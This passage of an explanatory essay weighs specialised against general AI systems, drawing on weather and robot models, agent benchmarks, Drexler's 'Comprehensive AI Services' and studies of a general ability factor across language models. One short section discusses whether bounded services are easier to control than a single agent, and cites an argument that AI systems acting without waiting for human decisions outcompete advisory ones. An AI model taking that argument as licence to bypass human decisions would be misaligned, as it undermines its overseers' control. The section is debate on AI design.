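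Traditional weather forecasts solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, was more accurate than the leading European system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Both systems are specialised, so GraphCast's advantage came from learning from data rather than from being more general.

Microsoft's Aurora, published in Nature in 2025, is a broader model than GraphCast. Microsoft trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data from many sources, then fine-tuned separate versions for tasks such as predicting air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. In Microsoft's tests, it also beat GraphCast on most measures of ordinary weather. Aurora had more parameters and more varied data, so its breadth may not fully explain the result. But general training on the atmosphere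 helped it predict air pollution, for which records cover only a few years.

### Robots

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned its control tasks by imitating the recorded behaviour of experts, most of which were specialised programs. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, but that is a modest standard, and the specialists usually remained better.

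A project by Google DeepMind and many university laboratories came closer to a matched comparison a year later. The researchers combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained a network of 35 million parameters on a mixture of them. In laboratories with little data, it succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed, but in laboratories with plenty of data, it did no better than the same network trained only on the local recordings. A model with 55 billion parameters did better than both versions.

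The small network had learned from the local recordings in both cases, so a shortage of data can't explain why the mixture brought no gain. The researchers concluded that the network was too small to fit all the data. The larger model had also trained on text and pictures from the web, so size alone doesn't explain its success. Still, this comparison gives the clearest sign of any here that tasks compete for capacity.

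More recent systems depend even more on data from other robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which controls wheeled robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Examples of such robots doing household tasks made up only 2.4% of the first stage of its training. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. When the company left out the data from other kinds of robot, performance dropped substantially. Collecting data in real homes is slow, so there may never be enough to train a household specialist on that data alone.

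Specialists do much better when a robot can practise in simulation. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich trained a drone to race around one course, mostly in a simulator, and it beat three human champions. The drone had to pass a fixed series of gates as quickly as possible, so its designers could measure success exactly and generate as much practice as they needed. A kitchen robot is harder to train this way because no existing simulator reproduces everything that can happen in a kitchen.

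### Which tasks favour which system?

Specialists lead by the most when they can practise without limit and score every attempt exactly, as chess engines and racing drones can. Programming contests also have exact scores, but o3 beat the specialist there because developers can use the same scores to train a general model. Programming problems suit a language model too, because they are written descriptions and draw on many methods. A chess engine, by contrast, needs no knowledge of the world outside the board and can examine an enormous number of positions during a game.

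An unusual data format also favours specialists. Designers can build the form of protein structures, weather maps or chess positions into the network. QUEEN does much worse without its chess network, when it receives the same information as text. But a system built for a special format can still handle a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold 3 and Aurora both do, and they beat narrower rivals.

General models do best when a task depends on wide knowledge and is posed in ordinary language, as with medical exams and difficult diagnoses. They also have an advantage when there is little task-specific data. The usual way to combine broad and local knowledge is to fine-tune a general model. This worked for the radiology impressions, where the model had to write like a particular group of radiologists and could not have learned their preferred style and length from general medical knowledge.

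The date of a comparison can matter as much as the task. A specialist made from a general model often beats that model but then loses to a newer general model, as o1-ioi did. Its developers can specialise the newer model too, but the lead lasts only if they keep doing this or if the specialist has something that general models don't gain as they improve. Examples include a hospital's private records or an engine that can search ahead.

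## Does the fixed-size trade-off limit general AI systems?

Even if a network of fixed size loses some performance with every task it learns, specialised AI will outperform general AI only if the general system can't be larger than the specialised one and must keep all its skills in its weights. Neither condition holds for the general systems that companies now sell. Cost is a better argument for specialised AI, because a small model that does one job can be much cheaper to run.

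### Developers choose the size

A network's size usually stays fixed during a training run, but its developer can choose a larger size for the next run. The increase needn't be large. By the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted, covering four times as many languages takes only 1.4 times as many parameters.

A specialist can grow too, but once it has room for everything its task requires, more parameters bring little benefit. With scarce data they can make it worse, as they did in six of Kim's Atari games. A growing generalist can therefore catch up with a specialist that has stopped improving. Size won't help if the tasks interfere for a reason other than limited capacity, as the YouTube communities did. A larger model also needs more memory, and more computation for each answer unless it leaves most of its weights unused.

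### Skills outside the weights

A general system can look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a hundred million records the length of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would fill about 2.4 billion parameters. Keeping the records in a searchable database frees that space and lets the system's owner correct a record without retraining the model. But searching and reading the results takes time, and the model will still fail if the search misses the right record or if it doesn't search when it should. Lookup also works better for facts than for skills such as chess, where reading a manual doesn't make a beginner an expert.

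A model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't overwrite earlier learning, but the model has to process them again for every job. If an insurer's instructions are 2,000 tokens long, the model processes two billion tokens of instructions to handle a million letters. Fine-tuning stores the task in the weights, so the instructions don't have to be repeated. *String* (2026) measured a similar saving with *agents*, which are models that work through a task in steps, issuing commands and reading the results. Fine-tuning four models on a single interface cut the text they generated per task by half to four-fifths, because they no longer had to explore the interface first.

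Long prompts have another weakness. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research showing that a model is more likely to make errors when its earlier mistakes remain in the text it is working from.

Calling a specialist program uses very little of the network's capacity. A language model that returns Stockfish's moves plays chess as well as Stockfish. However, the model must recognise when to call the program and give it the right input, and somebody must have built the program.

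If no suitable program exists, the model may be able to write one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used 729 business tasks to compare agents that used ready-made tools, agents that clicked through web pages, and agents that typed commands into a terminal, where they could write and run code. The terminal agents succeeded most often, and did so on every platform in a repeat test with two smaller open models of about 30 billion parameters.

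A system with a chess engine attached is arguably just using a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers build the strongest specialists and combine them where necessary. Tool use therefore gives no reason to expect specialists to disappear. But it undermines the argument from fixed-size networks, because the combined system does many jobs and can still play chess as well as the engine.

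### Small models for repetitive work

The strongest case for specialists concerns the many small, repetitive steps in an agent's work. In a 2025 position paper, Belcak and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that agents use only a narrow part of what a language model can do but need its output in a strict format. A model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can learn this through fine-tuning. According to *Exstill*, they estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. NVIDIA sells chips for both small and large models, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would benefit the company. However, the figures are estimates from a paper arguing for small models.

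Later tests support the argument for narrow jobs. *Exstill* describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to choose among more than ten thousand tools and beat a model with 402 billion parameters on ToolBench, a test built from real programming interfaces. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 350 million parameters passed 77.55% of its tests, while the other models trailed by 47 to 75 percentage points. Even the best of those passed only about 30%, so they may have been unfamiliar with the format or far weaker than the strongest models available.

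The *String* experiment allows a closer comparison because it fine-tuned a small and a large model from the same family, Gemma 4. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 13 of 20 tasks to 16, which matched the 31-billion-parameter model's score before its own fine-tuning. The larger model improved from 16 to 18. With only 20 tasks, differences of two or three could be chance.

Small models do much worse than large ones on long and varied jobs. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the best large systems completed 87.4% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work such as repairing software and configuring computers, while the strongest small models completed 28.8%. With more attempts, small models found correct solutions more often, but they still had difficulty identifying which ones were correct.

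Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. *When Is Smaller Greener?* cites Mittal's finding that a formula of this kind describes agents well and that larger models are more reliable per step.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
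| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Suppose the small model has the lower reliability and costs a tenth as much per attempt. At 50 steps, the large model succeeds about eight times as often, so the small one still costs slightly less per success if it can keep trying. At 100 steps, the large model succeeds about 62 times as often, and the small one would cost more per success even at a thirtieth of the price. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, and *Blind Spots* found that small models are poor at this.

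Reliability per step doesn't fully explain how many tasks a model completes. In *System1-Arena* (2026), nine models chose the right step between 67.4% and 71.3% of the time, but the share of whole tasks they completed ranged from 5.7% to 32.9%. Perhaps some models recover better from their mistakes. *System1-Arena* also compared five models specialised for quick decisions with their general counterparts. Three of the specialised models did better on isolated decisions, by 2.9 to 11 percentage points, but all five did worse at choosing steps in longer tasks, by 1.2 to 19.3 points.

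The price of a large model may be small compared with the value of the work. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared agents using a large and a small model on the same 40 tasks. With one set of instructions, the large model succeeded on 26.7 percentage points more of the tasks and cost 2.7 cents more per task, so each additional success cost about 10 cents. That is well worth paying if a failure wastes ten minutes of an employee's time, but far too much for sorting a letter.

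The 2025 survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. This seems sensible for repetitive work, provided the system can recognise a hard case before the small model gets it wrong.

### Drexler's services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed a future he called "Comprehensive AI Services". He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they could do everything people want done, including developing new services. No single system would need to be a general agent with its own long-term goals, because the collection as a whole would be general.

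Drexler based his argument on how engineers develop technology, not on limits to network capacity. He also thought that bounded services would be easier to control than one powerful agent. A service could still use a very broad model internally. Showing that a large network can learn many tasks therefore doesn't refute his argument.

One objection to Drexler's proposal is that a system trained on a whole job may beat an assembly of services, because information gets lost whenever one service hands work to another. For example, a translation service that receives one sentence of a contract can't use the rest of the contract to interpret it. Another objection draws on Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argued that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise people, since they don't have to wait for a human decision and can learn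 from the results. Drexler's services can also act within their assigned tasks, which weakens this objection.

The AI systems companies have built since 2019 fit parts of both views. Companies offer many separate AI services, but many of them run on the same few general models, with different instructions and tools.

Garfinkel has given three reasons to expect more general systems. The first is scarce data. He suggests that if we had a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the best way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train it on sonnets alone. There are far too few for that, so it helps to train on other English text first. He adds that developers might still turn the result into a narrow system before releasing it.

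His second reason is that people often don't know in advance which tasks they will need done. Finding or building a narrow system for each new task may take longer than asking a general one. The third is the effort of coordinating separate systems, which he compares to three people cooking a meal together, who have to decide who does what and keep track of each other's progress. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 1,225 among fifty.

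Garfinkel thinks a supporter of Drexler would answer the second and third points by predicting that automated research will become very good at producing and coordinating new systems, though he is unsure whether this answer is convincing. The prediction helps less with the first point, because faster engineering doesn't add to the Shakespeare a specialist can learn from. A general model could write imitation sonnets for the specialist to learn from, but then the specialist would depend on a generalist.

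### Cells, species and workers

People often argue for specialised AI with examples from biology and economics. Human workers specialise partly because they learn slowly and have limited time. If a profession takes ten years to learn and a person has 45 years for study and work, someone with one profession can practise for 35 years, and someone with two for only 25. Every new surgeon also has to learn from the beginning, however many surgeons there already are.

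Software needs to learn a skill only once, because its owner can then copy it. If it costs $10 million to add law to a medical model, and copies of the model answer a billion questions, the added training costs one cent per question. Copies can also work in a hospital and a law firm at the same time. The main reasons for human specialisation are therefore much weaker for software. The cost of running a large model remains, since every copy has to store the legal knowledge even when it answers only medical questions.

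Cells are a poor example of narrow systems. Nearly every cell in a human body contains the same full set of genes, and a nerve cell differs from a muscle cell mainly in which genes it uses. They can't swap jobs because their physical forms differ. A muscle cell is packed with fibres that contract, while a nerve cell may need a long, thin extension to carry signals. Software has no physical form to limit it in this way, and the closest match to a cell may be a copy of a general model with instructions for one job.

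Species face trade-offs like those in a small network. A mole's forelimbs are good for digging but couldn't also serve as wings. But a mole can't acquire a bat's abilities by breeding with one, whereas DeepSeek could train several specialist models and combine most of what they had learned into a single model. Changing conditions can also favour generalists such as rats, which eat almost anything.

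Goldfeder and colleagues extend the comparison to markets, arguing that buyers will abandon AI models that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the fields that matter, just as competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. This is plausible, but competition favours whichever system offers the best value, which may be a general one.

Their own goal also involves a lot of generality. They want systems that can *adapt* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. A system that could specialise in almost anything would be narrow only after it had adapted, and its general ability to learn would be a more remarkable achievement than the specialised skill it ended up with.

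### A generalist in a market of specialists

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets up a small market in which AI agents compete for work. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves suitable bid for the turn. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If an agent pays 5 for its turn and the next winner pays it 7, it gains 2. Success at the task brings a reward from outside the market. All agents pay rent, and those that run out of money are replaced by new ones. Rich agents also produce modified copies of themselves.

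In one test, the agents answered questions about company finances. Each specialist had one tool, such as web search or a search of official filings. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth of the 30 training tasks, then fell back to one. The two main groups of specialists grew to five to eight agents each.

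Qi and colleagues attribute this to the agents' instructions, which changed as the market developed. The specialist in filings learned to check details such as the fiscal year and whether a figure covered the whole company. The generalist accumulated broad advice to be careful, which gave it little advantage at any particular step.

All the agents used the same language model with the same frozen weights and differed only in their instructions and tools, so the experiment can't show that a network does worse when it learns more tasks. The specialists were general models in narrow roles, and the result concerns how to divide work among them. The number of surviving agents also depends partly on the rules of the auction. For example, each new agent automatically outbids its rivals the first time it competes.

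The accuracy results are modest too. On the 20 financial test questions, the market of specialists averaged 52.5%, against 45% for a single agent with every tool, a difference of one and a half questions. In mathematics, the market averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% reported for a single unrestricted agent. The 57.0% given in the paper's summary was the market's best run.

Another part of the study supports generality. In scientific problems, the agent that did the calculations gradually acquired instructions for checking its own work, which had been a separate agent's job. An early success took ten steps and used all five kinds of agent, while a later one took three steps and used three kinds, although 14 agents were available. The two problems were different, so the later one may have been easier, but the agent does seem to have become more useful by taking over part of another agent's job.

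### Is the general factor shrinking?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a *general factor*, a single score that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible, typically 40% to 60%. Krakauer (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He sees evidence that models are becoming more specialised, although a strong general factor remains.

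Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, he calculated the general factor's share separately in each period:

| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

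The percentage fell from 92% to 64%, but the last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for his significance test. He found no statistically significant second factor in any group that he could test. Sample size also affects the percentages. With three models, a single factor always accounts for at least half of the variation, even if the tests have nothing in common.

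His better evidence comes from the two middle periods, each with five tests and seven models. The share fell from 92% in the first to 77% in the second. He thinks the models really diverged, as developers began to use different designs and train more heavily for programming or reasoning. He may be right, but seven models are very few. The tests may also have contributed to the fall, because when most models approach full marks, the differences between them become small and quirks of particular questions affect the results more.

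When Krakauer combined all the periods, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the five tests, partly because newer models were better at everything. After he removed this trend, the share was 77%, still well above the usual figure for people.

Larger samples also show a strong general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 to analyse 96 model configurations on 12 tests, though some configurations were the same model with different settings. One factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and standard statistical tests did not support adding a second. Yet Zhu could usually predict a model's missing test scores slightly better with several factors than with one, so a single score leaves out some information.

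Other studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with up to two further factors. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6%. These studies used different tests and models, so the figures don't form a trend, but they give no sign that the general factor is disappearing.

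Even a real decline wouldn't show that individual models had become narrower. Suppose four models' scores in mathematics and programming are 95 and 95, 95 and 90, 90 and 95, and 90 and 90. All four are good at both subjects, but a model's score in one doesn't help predict its score in the other, so a single factor accounts for only half of the variation, the lowest share possible with two tests.
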